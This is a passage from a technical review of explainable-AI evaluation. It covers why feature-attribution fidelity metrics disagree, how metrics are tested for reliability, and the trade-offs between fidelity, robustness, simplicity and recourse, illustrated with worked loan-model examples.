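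Metrics in the same family can disagree. Suppose an explanation names an applicant's long employment record, which was keeping the refusal score down. Disturbing that record raises the score by 0.2. PGI counts this as 0.2 in the explanation's favour, but comprehensiveness counts it as 0.2 against, because it rewards only falls in the score.

Changing the comparisons can reverse a ranking even if the assessment rule stays the same. The area over the perturbation curve uses the same rule as comprehensiveness but averages the fall over successive feature removals. In the A, B, C example, removing the features in the order A, B, C gives falls of 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 after zero, one, two and three removals, with a mean of 0.35. The order C, A, B gives 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.30. The order that starts with A therefore scores higher, although C scores higher than A on comprehensiveness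 when the rationale has only one feature.

Infidelity alone can also produce a reversal, depending on which features the evaluator removes. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the best attribution is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C, because removing A or B has no effect. The Shapley values, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, have an infidelity of 0.06. If the evaluator removes A and B together, the Shapley values predict the fall of 0.6 exactly, while the previously best attribution predicts no fall.

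### Rival concepts, different specifications or measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues use ideas from measurement theory in the social sciences to distinguish three possible sources of disagreement. Researchers may have *rival concepts* of fidelity, as people have rival concepts of fairness. They may share a concept but define it precisely in different ways, giving it *different specifications*. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use *different indicators* of it, each with its own errors. Better measurement can fix errors in the indicators, but choosing between specifications requires deciding which claim matters for the intended use.

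They argue that different specifications best explain why the metrics disagree. All eight metrics judge an explanation by the same kind of evidence, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. They differ in the claim they test, how they alter the inputs, and how they summarize the results. They also argue, without relying on the rewritten metrics, that a rationale is only a list of features. It doesn't show whether the prediction depends on those features or whether they are enough to support it, so someone has to choose a claim before anyone can judge whether that claim is accurate.

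This argument is convincing for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the A, B, C example, the score does not depend on A, since it stays at 0.9 when A is removed, but A is nearly enough by itself, since A alone gives 0.7. Each metric correctly measures a different thing, so more precise measurement could not reconcile them.

The case against rival concepts of fidelity as the cause of the disagreement is weaker, because the framework's rules partly guarantee the result. They admit only metrics that judge the model by its scores on pairs of inputs, which excludes any metric based on a different concept. Shanklin and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the kinds of metric they analyse, but they mention one other concept, on which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. DeYoung and colleagues use something close to this concept alongside their score-based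 metrics. Some models in their benchmark first select a passage and then predict from that passage alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard these passages as inherently faithful rationales and don't report comprehensiveness or sufficiency for them.

Their argument against treating the metrics as different indicators of the same property also has a gap. They point out that each rewritten metric reproduces the original's ranking exactly, and conclude that the metrics must define different quantities. But different quantities can indicate the same property, as the height of a mercury column and the electrical resistance of a wire both indicate temperature. A difference in formulas therefore does not show that researchers meant to measure different properties.

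The choice of baseline can be part of a metric's specification or a source of measurement error, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) simulated data in which one feature averages 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. In a typical case, this feature gets an attribution of about 2 with a baseline of zero and about 0 with the average as the baseline. Both numbers are right, because the first is the feature's whole contribution and the second is its contribution relative to an average case. If the evaluator specifically wants one of these contrasts, the baseline is part of the specification. If the evaluator only wants to simulate a missing feature and would accept any neutral value, the difference between baselines is better understood as measurement error.

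Results from real explanations often don't show why two metrics disagree. Dhaini and colleagues applied two fidelity metrics to language models' written explanations. On the common-sense questions, the metrics gave conflicting labels to an average of 150 explanations per model. The first metric labelled 104 of these faithful and the second labelled the other 46 faithful. If both metrics measured the same thing and one had a stricter cut-off, all the conflicts would run in the same direction. The 46 cases rule out that account, but they could come from either a difference in what the metrics test or random error.

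### What readers take a highlight to mean

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposed a way to complete it. They studied text models in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor sees only those words. Researchers usually accept such highlights as faithful because the predictor has no other input.

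Jacovi and Goldberg show that this guarantee is not enough. The selector could make the decision itself and encode it in the pattern of highlights, for example by highlighting the beginning of the text for one answer and the end for another. To check whether the patterns carried such information, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the classifier reached 69% for one model and 54% for another. This does not prove that the predictor used the positions, as they note, but nothing in the design prevents it from doing so.

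The highlighted words can also conceal the real reason for a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that mentions Iran and says the writer was disappointed that the film was so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. A reader would conclude that the model based its prediction on the writer's disappointment.

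Jacovi and Goldberg propose that an explanation should accurately describe the steps that led to the output, and that these steps should match what people assume when they see the explanation. They call this *aligned faithfulness*. People may take a highlight to be a summary that the model made before deciding, or evidence that it picked out afterwards. A model that selects words before predicting can't guarantee either. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reverse the order, so that the model predicts from the full text and then selects words from which it would make the same prediction. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the decision, but not that they include all the evidence for it.

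In the A, B, C example with a cut-off of 0.5, this procedure could name A, which gives 0.7 alone, but not C, which gives 0.3, so it agrees with sufficiency. This suits a reader who understands the highlight as supporting evidence. But a reader would be wrong to infer that the outcome would have been different without A, because B would have kept the score at 0.9.

Shanklin and colleagues agree that fidelity depends on what people take an explanation to claim, but they ask what justifies attributing one claim to it instead of another. Readers' assumptions can't always settle this, because readers may disagree, or a law may specify what an explanation has to disclose, as it does for the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. Jacovi and Goldberg say that different uses may require different alignments. Their proposal is therefore best understood as one way of choosing a specification,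 and using it requires finding out what the readers of a particular explanation assume.

### Metrics that are bad measures

Another view is that some metrics conflict because they measure fidelity badly. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives evidence against comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It describes an algorithm that manipulates a model's scores on these metrics by detecting which kind of input the model has received. On a set of medical articles, the manipulation raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66, while the model's F1 score, which measures task performance, stayed at 58.2. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, about four times LIME's score on the original model.

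This is strong evidence that a high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation, but it doesn't explain the A, B, C reversal. The manipulation improved LIME's scores on both metrics, whereas the reversal occurs in an unmanipulated model. The manipulated model also does respond differently to altered inputs, so the metrics record its responses correctly. The problem is that people may never give the model such inputs in ordinary use.

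Different scales don't explain the reversal either. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses normalized versions of the two metrics to make comparisons across models and tasks fairer. For a single model output, the normalization rescales every explanation's score in the same way, so it can't reverse the ranking.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes a way to decide which metrics to trust, called diagnosticity:

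diagnosticity = P( the metric ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v )

To estimate this probability, researchers need pairs of explanations where they already know which is more faithful. They can pair a plausible explanation with a random one, and a metric that often favours the random one is a bad measure under any reasonable specification. But neither A nor C is the more faithful explanation until someone specifies which claim the explanation is supposed to express. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a metric can reliably measure a requirement that is wrong for the use in question.

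### True to the model or true to the data

When two features are correlated, an evaluator also has to decide whether an explanation should credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs an applicant's total debt and ignores their monthly repayments. Debt and repayments are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The applicant is one standard deviation above average on both, so the output is 1.

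Computing Shapley values requires the model's average output when only some features are known. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of filling in the unknown features. The *interventional* approach ignores their correlation with the known features, while the *observational* approach uses values that are typical given the known ones.

| Known features | Average output, interventional | Average output, observational |
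|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Debt | 1 | 1 |
| Repayments | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders in which the features can become known gives interventional Shapley values of 1 for debt and 0 for repayments, and observational values of 0.55 and 0.45. Chen and colleagues call the interventional values true to the model, because they credit only features the model uses, and the observational values true to the data, because they reflect correlations in the data.

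An evaluator faces the same choice whenever a fidelity metric requires removing a feature. Suppose a rationale names only repayments. If the evaluator replaces debt without regard to repayments, the output averages 0 and sufficiency is 1, the same as if the rationale had named nothing. If the evaluator instead fills in a debt typical of someone with these repayments, the output averages 0.9 and sufficiency is 0.1. The rationale then looks almost perfect, even though it names a feature the model never uses.

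Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application. For loans, they trained a model to predict defaults and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features, in rank order, with their average values and measured the change in predicted risk. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much more. However, the test favoured that ranking, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. The experiment shows that interventional values suit someone who wants to know how the model would respond to such changes, but not that applicants could make them one at a time.

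The result was different when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a sparse model, which tends to pick only a few features from each correlated group. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. But the interventional values also improved when the researchers trained a model that spread its weights across correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the observational values took six hours.

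Observational values can be useful even when the model itself is under investigation. Chen and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a model that predicted mortality without body mass index. The observational values still gave body mass index some credit because it was correlated with features the model did use. An auditor could use this to detect a model that relies on proxies for a sensitive feature its developers had excluded, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple analysis of correlations could also reveal the proxies.

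Part of this disagreement is about what to explain. The researcher looking for genes uses the model only to find a biological mechanism. If fidelity means accuracy about a model's behaviour, an attribution that recovers the right genes may be useful without being faithful. Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most uses of explainable AI, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the question a source of controversy.

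The choice also affects what counts as an unstable explanation. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software library of explanation metrics, describe a model that uses only one of two highly correlated features. After retraining, the model may use the other feature, and a faithful explanation will change with it. Someone who expected the explanation to describe the data might call the method unstable, even though it described the model correctly before and after retraining.

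## How can one tell a faulty metric from a real conflict?

When two metrics rank explanations in opposite orders, an evaluator needs to prioritize one only if both work. If one is faulty, the evaluator should drop it, because giving it a priority would only change how much its errors affect the result.

Researchers can test a fidelity metric without knowing the correct explanation. They can give it two explanations, one almost certainly worse than the other, and see which gets the better score. They can also check whether its scores stay stable when nothing important has changed. Researchers developed the main tests of this kind on image and text classifiers between 2019 and 2023, and a 2025 study extended one to language models.

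### Real explanations against random ones

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* estimated the diagnosticity of six fidelity metrics, meaning how often each gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Each pair explained a model's output on a film review or news item. One explanation came from a standard method such as LIME or integrated gradients, and the other gave every word a random number between 0 and 1. A standard method may occasionally be less faithful than random numbers, but the paper proves that if the chance of this is below ε, the estimate is off by less than ε. The researchers drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models (a convolutional network and BERT, an early transformer).

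| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity, as a correlation | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of attributions with output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

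The last metric looks far worse than a coin toss because the calculation counts ties as failures. Removing one word rarely changes a prediction, so both explanations usually score 0. This makes the metric uninformative about most explanations, but it doesn't mean that the metric scores random ones higher.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both pass the test with similar results, so an evaluator has no good reason to dismiss either as broken when they rank two explanations in opposite orders, as in the A, B, C example. But the test is easy, and a metric that scores real explanations above random numbers three times out of four may still fail to separate two good methods. The test probably also favored comprehensiveness, because LIME and one other method in the study compute their attributions by removing words, much as the metric does.

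A metric can pass the diagnosticity test in one study and fail it in another. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, the normalised versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency had average diagnosticities of only 0.394 and 0.349. These versions set some score changes to zero, which creates ties, and the study also used different attribution methods and partly different models and datasets. It is unclear how much each difference contributed to the low values. An evaluator should therefore run the test on the model and data in question rather than rely on a published pass.

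### Written explanations from language models

When explanations are sentences, the worse one must still make sense, because a metric might reject random words merely for being nonsense. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such explanations by changing what the model treats as true. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they would make one copy of a model treat her as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer no, but for different reasons, so the explanation that she is a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

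They tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which gives up to eight results per metric. No metric was significantly better than 0.5 in all eight. The steadiest metric rewords the model's step-by-step reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It beat 0.5 in five cases, with diagnosticities between 0.56 and 0.61. Another metric replaces the reasoning with dots and checks how far the model's prediction changes. On the same fact-checking questions, its diagnosticity was 0.824 for Qwen and 0.280 for Gemma. A developer who validated this metric on Qwen and then used it on Gemma would pick the wrong explanation most of the time.

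Such a test is valid only if the edit worked. If the first copy still treats Rihanna as a singer, the supposedly faithful explanation isn't faithful. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the explanation that matched its edit than to the rival one. The models nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on a task about analogies. The analogy results are therefore weak evidence against any metric. The 0.280 is harder to attribute to failed edits, because it comes from the task where the edits worked best.

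Ties also affect diagnosticity. One metric that gives only yes-or-no verdicts had a diagnosticity of 0.000 on every task. Zaman and Srivastava also tested replacing the reasoning with dots. On fact-checking questions with Qwen, this metric's diagnosticity was 0.008 when they scored it as a yes-or-no verdict and 0.824 when they used the change in the model's prediction score. A metric can therefore fail because of how researchers code its output, even if the idea behind it is sound. Larger versions of Qwen, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, showed no consistent improvement on the four metrics tested.

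### Mild and severe disturbances

Reacting to changes that shouldn't matter is another sign of a faulty metric. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a tool that tests for this fault and for the opposite one, failing to react when something important has changed.

MetaQuantus disturbs the input or the model instead of altering the explanation directly, because anyone can check how the prediction changed, but nobody could verify how much worse an altered explanation was. A disturbance is mild if the predicted class stays the same and severe if it changes. For photographs, the mild version adds random noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel, and the severe version adds noise of up to 1. To disturb the model, it multiplies the weights by random numbers, which stay close to 1 in the mild version and vary widely in the severe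 one. It then recomputes the explanations, scores them again, and compares the new scores with the old.

The comparison produces four numbers between 0 and 1, and their average is the *meta-consistency* score. Two metrics of fidelity had these results on ImageNet photographs when the researchers disturbed the input:

| What MetaQuantus measures (higher is better) | Pixel flipping | Faithfulness correlation |
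|---|---|---|
| Scores stay similar after mild noise | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Methods keep their ranks after mild noise | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Scores change after severe noise | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Scores get worse after severe noise | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Meta-consistency | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Faithfulness correlation is Bhatt and colleagues' metric based on random subsets of features. Its score of 0.34 is a serious failure because the experiment ranked only three explanation methods, and each would keep its place one time in three if they were shuffled at random. Noise too faint to change the prediction made the ranking no more stable than a random shuffle. If this metric conflicts with another in a similar set-up, the conflict is more likely to be noise than a real trade-off. Averaging over more subsets might make the metric more stable, and an evaluator should try that before dropping it.

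The 0.52 in the first row looks low, but it is about what a sound metric can be expected to score. It is an average p-value from a statistical test of whether the metric's scores have shifted. If the noise has no systematic effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. A sound metric whose scores fluctuate slightly will therefore not reach a meta-consistency of 1, so meta-consistency scores are more useful for comparing metrics than as marks out of one.

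Averaged over disturbances of the input and the model, pixel flipping scored 0.698 and faithfulness correlation 0.480. The two robustness metrics, max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate, scored 0.610 and 0.615. With standard deviations of about 0.07, that difference is too small to favor either one.

Severe disturbances can expose a metric that hardly depends on the explanation. The pointing game gives credit if the highest-ranked pixel lies inside the object people marked in the photograph. After severe noise was added to the model's weights, the pointing game's scores got worse in only about 3% of cases. Hedström and colleagues suggest that even a scattered heat map can pass when the marked object fills much of the picture.

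However, a metric that doesn't react to severe noise isn't always faulty. If noise in a credit model's weights turns a refusal into an approval, the recomputed explanation may describe the altered model perfectly, so a fidelity metric should give it a good score. An explanation of a ruined model can also be as short as one of a working model, so its clarity score needn't fall either. Unstable scores after mild noise are therefore stronger evidence of a faulty metric than stable scores after severe noise.

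### Reliability across images

Psychologists also have to assess tests of things they can't observe directly, and Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their methods. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the explanation methods by their scores on a metric. Agreement between the raters is Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

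An α of 1 means the metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image, and an α of 0 means the order varies randomly between images. The experiment also measured whether different methods score well on the same images, and whether different metrics give similar scores to the same heat maps. It used a network trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, four explanation methods, and an edge detector, which draws outlines without any information about the network.

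Tomsett and colleagues found that the metrics could be unreliable for individual heat maps and did not measure the same notion of fidelity. The metrics could agree so little because of noise or because they test different things.

A low α is also ambiguous. The metric may be faulty, or one explanation method may really be more faithful on some images and less on others, in which case even a perfect metric would rank the methods differently from image to image. Either way, a developer can't use the average ranking to predict which method will be best on the next image.

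Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, showed how much α depends on the model and the data. They joined four photographs into a mosaic, two of them from the class to be explained, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on those two. With ResNet50, this metric had an α of 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars, and 0.71 on mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With VGG11, an older and shallower network, α stayed below 0.6 throughout. A metric that is reliable enough for choosing a method on one network may therefore be too erratic on another.

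### Inputs the model has never seen

Many fidelity metrics remove features, which can make the metric unreliable. A photograph with grey holes, a sentence with missing words, or a loan application with an income of zero may be unlike anything in the training data. If the model's score then falls, the cause may be the unusual input rather than the loss of a feature the model relied on.

A simple loan model shows how much depends on the replacement value. Suppose the refusal score rises by 0.10 for each missed payment and falls by 0.005 for each thousand of income. An applicant with three missed payments and an income of 20,000 has a score of 0.80. The average applicant has two missed payments and an income of 50,000. One rationale names missed payments and the other names income:

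| Feature named | Comprehensiveness, baseline of zero | Comprehensiveness, average as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Income | −0.10 | 0.15 |

The ranking reverses even though the features don't interact. The same baseline can be reasonable for one feature and damaging for another. Replacing three missed payments with zero sensibly compares the applicant with someone who has a clean record. Replacing the income with zero makes the applicant poorer and raises the refusal score, and the model's response may be arbitrary if nobody in the training data had an income of zero.

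To remove pixels from an image, researchers have replaced them with black, the average colour, or random colours, often without giving a reason. Tomsett and colleagues found that such differences in calculation can significantly affect the measured fidelity.

One remedy is to train a network on images with the same kind of damage. A procedure called ROAR removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training image and trains a new network on the results. If the explanation found the right pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. This takes a lot of computation, and it tests a new network instead of the one that needs explaining. The results can also be misleading because the shape of the removed region can reveal the image's class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

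Suppose the task is to determine whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR removes pixels on that side. The new network can then learn to answer "left" whenever the hole is on the left. Its accuracy stays high, and the good explanation gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing tells about another:

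I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here x′ is the image with its holes filled, C is the class, and M is the mask that marks which pixels are missing. The bar means "given". The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. Only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels, bears on the quality of the explanation. The second term is the information in the shape of the hole. The third is what the mask would still add to the filled image. If every removed pixel has the same conspicuous colour, the filled image already reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all the information in the shape.

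Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the mask hard to recover by estimating the missing pixels from the remaining ones with a linear rule and adding noise. The last two terms then nearly cancel. Rong and colleagues report that with this filling, skipping the retraining did not significantly change the results and reduced computation by up to 99%.

ROAD also made the rankings depend much less on whether the evaluator removes the most important or the least important pixels first. Removing the least important pixels first keeps the most important ones in place, so it tests much the same claim as sufficiency. The opposite order resembles comprehensiveness. A disagreement between the two orders can therefore look like the real conflict between those two metrics. If changing how the removed pixels are filled in eliminates most of the disagreement, the damage to the images probably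 caused it.

ROAD does not make the baseline neutral. If the neighbouring pixels predict a removed pixel well, ROAD restores nearly its original value, so the removal has little effect on the model. This resembles the observational approach, one of those Chen and colleagues compared, and is a poor fit for an evaluator who wants to know how the model responds to a change in one feature alone. A loan application has no neighbouring pixels, so a bank would need another way to generate realistic replacements.

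For text, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* proposes a gentler form of removal. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the method blanks out a random part of that list in proportion to the word's attribution. This raised the diagnosticity of normalised comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.529 and that of normalised sufficiency from 0.349 to 0.462. Both gains were significant, but the scores are still too low to trust either metric in a close comparison.

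### Reliable metrics can measure the wrong thing

A good metric must be reliable, because a score that changes at random can't be measuring a stable quality, but a reliable metric can still be faulty. Fresz and colleagues point out that an explanation could get perfect scores on their mosaics by putting all its weight on a single pixel, which would help nobody. Their metrics also produced different rankings of the methods, even where each metric ranked them consistently across images. A complexity metric could likewise pass a reliability test on every image even if it ignored whether highlighted pixels are adjacent, the flaw that Klein and colleagues suspected in LATEC.

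Scores for the reliability of explanations have the same limit. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed an index that falls as an explanation changes more under small disturbances, such as noise, duplicated features, or minor updates to the model:

reliability = 1 / (1 + average change in the explanation)

On Sengupta and colleagues' benchmark, general measures of statistical dependence were steadier than gradient methods and methods based on Shapley values. Yet they describe two of the dependence measures, mutual information and HSIC, as non-explanatory baselines, because these summarise relationships across a whole dataset and do not attribute any single output.

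### An order of checks

Suppose a bank finds that comprehensiveness favours one rationale for a refusal and sufficiency favours another. It can look for the cheapest explanations of the conflict first:

1. Check the implementation. The bank should confirm whether a high or a low score is better, which output the metric tracks, and how the code treats ties and negative attributions. It can also run the metric on a linear model, whose coefficients show what each feature contributes.

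2. Change the baseline. The bank should repeat the comparison with several replacement values that real applicants could have, and it should choose them before seeing the scores, so that nobody can tune the settings to favour a method. If two reasonable baselines give opposite rankings, the bank has to decide which comparison the explanation is supposed to describe.

3. Estimate the sample noise. This means repeating the calculation on many applications and, if the metric uses random draws, with several sets of draws. If the difference between two methods is within the resulting margin of error, the bank should treat them as tied.

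4. Test reliability. Each metric should usually score a real explanation above a random one, and its rankings should survive changes too small to affect the decision. If a metric still fails after reasonable corrections, the bank should drop it and record why.

5. Consider the purpose. If both metrics have passed and the conflict remains, further testing of the metrics won't resolve it. The bank then has to decide whether the applicant needs to know which features the refusal depended on or which features were enough to support it.

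## Can one explanation be faithful, robust and simple at once?

Fidelity and robustness can conflict even when the metrics for both work as intended. For example, the one-feature function f(x) = |x| has a slope of −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. The inputs 0.1 and −0.1 are close together, and f gives both the value 0.1. Attributions equal to the slopes describe f exactly at each input, but they flip from +1 at 0.1 to −1 at −0.1.

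Suppose a developer wants an attribution w₁ at 0.1 and w₂ at −0.1 that are close to the true slopes and also close to each other. The developer can choose them to minimise

a[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ + 1)²] + b(w₁ − w₂)²

where a is the weight on fidelity and b is the weight on robustness. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are both zero:

a(w₁ − 1) + b(w₁ − w₂) = 0

a(w₂ + 1) − b(w₁ − w₂) = 0

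Adding these equations gives w₂ = −w₁, and substituting this into the first gives w₁ = a/(a + 2b).

| Weights | w₁ and w₂ | Fidelity error, (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ + 1)² | Robustness error, (w₁ − w₂)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 4 |
| b = a/2 | 1/2 and −1/2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| b = a | 1/3 and −1/3 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| a = 0, with w₂ = −w₁ | 0 and 0 | 2 | 0 |

Equal weights make the attributions steadier but less faithful. If x rises from 0.1 to 0.2, f rises by 0.1, but an attribution of 1/3 predicts a rise of only 0.033. No weights can bring both errors to zero, because the faithfulness error is zero only when the attributions are 1 and −1, and the robustness error is zero only when they are equal. For f(x) = 2x, an attribution of 2 at both inputs would make both errors zero. The conflict comes from the bend in the function, so better metrics would not remove it.

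### Many small effects

Fidelity conflicts with clarity when a model relies a little on each of many features. Suppose 100 features each add 0.005 to an applicant's refusal score, for a total of 0.50. The exact attribution has 100 equal entries and an entropy of ln 100, or 4.6, the highest possible value. A rationale that names any five features has a comprehensiveness of only 0.025. The developer could attribute 0.10 to each of five features instead, keeping the total at 0.50. This would lower the entropy to ln 5, or 1.6, but make each of the five attributions twenty times too large.

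Grouping the features can help. If 20 of them describe payment history, the explanation can accurately list payment history as adding 0.10. The applicant still doesn't learn which of the 20 mattered, and large effects that cancel out don't show in a group total.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) claims more generally that no single explanation that simplifies a model can remain faithful under every distribution of inputs. A simplification is wrong for some inputs, and if those inputs are rare, the errors barely lower its average fidelity score. Suppose a short rule reproduces a credit model's decision for every applicant except those under 21, who make up 2% of applicants. If the bank starts advertising to students and that share rises to 20%, the rule's error rate also rises to 20%, although neither the model nor the rule has changed. A fidelity score measured on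 past applicants may therefore not hold for new ones, but a short explanation can still work well for the applicants a bank actually has.

### Choosing the balance directly

Most explanation methods strike some balance between properties without letting the user set it. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, instead compute the explanation that minimises a weighted sum:

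total loss = Σ λᵢ Lᵢ(explanation)

Each loss Lᵢ measures how badly the explanation does on one property, and λᵢ is the weight the user gives that property. The |x| calculation above is a small case of this method, which they call property-optimised explanations, or POE. They use four properties:

| Property | What the loss adds up |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Squared distances between the attributions and the model's gradient |
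| Robustness | Squared distances between the explanations of different inputs, weighted by how similar the inputs are |
| Smoothness | Squared differences between the attributions of similar features, such as neighbouring pixels |
| Complexity | Absolute values of the attributions |

Tadesse and colleagues state that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model is linear, meaning that its gradient is the same everywhere. Perfect fidelity and perfect robustness are enough to require a linear model, because fidelity sets every attribution equal to the gradient and robustness requires the same attributions for every input.

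A model must be linear for one explanation to achieve the lowest possible loss on all four properties, but linearity is not sufficient. For f = 3x₁ + x₂, attributions of 3 and 1 are perfectly faithful and robust, but their complexity loss is 4 per input, whereas attributions of zero would have a complexity loss of 0. On these definitions, only a constant function allows the lowest possible loss on all four.

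If the developer knows in advance which inputs need explaining, they can find the attributions by solving a standard optimisation problem. For inputs that arrive later, Tadesse and colleagues treat the model's gradients as noisy measurements of a steadier explanation function, and estimate that function by Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. This version handles fidelity, robustness and smoothness, but not complexity. As they added reference points, its results quickly approached those of the version given all the inputs in advance, including in a test of a standard image network on 1,000 photographs.

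They compared POE with four other methods on simple functions such as cubics, sine waves and exponentials. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random points around the input. A setting δ controls how far those points spread, and in LIME it controls how far the altered inputs spread. AGG takes a weighted average of explanations from other methods. MOFAE uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find a collection of explanations that balance the properties differently.

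Developers might expect a larger δ to make SmoothGrad steadier at some cost in fidelity. On the cubic function, it reduced fidelity and left robustness unchanged. On the exponential function, changing δ could make SmoothGrad and LIME worse on both. For SmoothGrad, a short calculation shows why. The slope of x³ is 3x², and its average over normally distributed points around x, with standard deviation δ, is 3x² + 3δ². The slope of eˣ is eˣ, and its average is eˣ multiplied by e^(δ²/2). With δ = 1, this gives:

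| Function | True slopes at x = 1 and x = 2 | Gap | Smoothed slopes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3 and 12 | 9 | 6 and 15 | 9 |
| eˣ | 2.7 and 7.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 and 12.2 | 7.7 |

Smoothing adds the same amount to every slope of the cubic, so the attributions become wrong without moving closer together. It multiplies every slope of the exponential by about 1.65, which makes the attributions wrong and moves them further apart.

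AGG let users set the weights, but it could only mix the six SmoothGrad and LIME explanations it started from. On the cubic function, its results were worse than POE's. MOFAE often left out part of the range of best trade-offs, and users couldn't direct it toward a particular balance. For most of the functions, POE was the only method that covered the whole range.

POE had an advantage because the experiments scored every method on the same losses that POE minimises. They also gave every pair of inputs the same weight in the robustness loss, however far apart the inputs were. To count as robust, an explanation therefore had to stay nearly constant over the whole range from −5 to 5, whereas robustness usually concerns only similar inputs. SmoothGrad averages over nearby points and might do better on a local measure. The experiments show that a developer can choose a point on the trade-off,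 but not how to set the weights. They had no human participants, so they don't show which point helps users.

### Recourse and continuity

People may also want an explanation to show them how to change a decision, which researchers call recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models no attribution method can both provide recourse and be continuous. They count an attribution as providing recourse if it points towards an input that would satisfy the user and that the user can reach. Continuity means that, for a fixed model, the explanations of two inputs converge as the inputs do.

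Suppose a user wants to raise f(x) = x² by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Moving left by 2 changes f by (x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x, which is at least 1 if x is 0.75 or less. By symmetry, moving right works if x is −0.75 or more. An attribution whose sign gives the user a direction that works must be negative below −0.75, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.75, where only moving right works. If the attribution is continuous, it must pass through zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though both would work.

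The theorem applies when the user's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. It excludes the trivial cases in which users can never be satisfied or are always satisfied already. It also assumes that the possible inputs include a line segment along which the user can move freely, up to a maximum distance shorter than the segment. Under these conditions, recourse and continuity are incompatible for at least one continuous model.

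Other models allow both. If the goal is to be accepted and the accepted inputs form a convex region (one without holes or dents), every rejected input has a single nearest accepted input, and an attribution that points there is continuous. If the model instead accepts everything outside a circle, someone at the centre is equally far from acceptance in every direction. People on opposite sides of the centre need opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues expect such problems with most non-trivial models.

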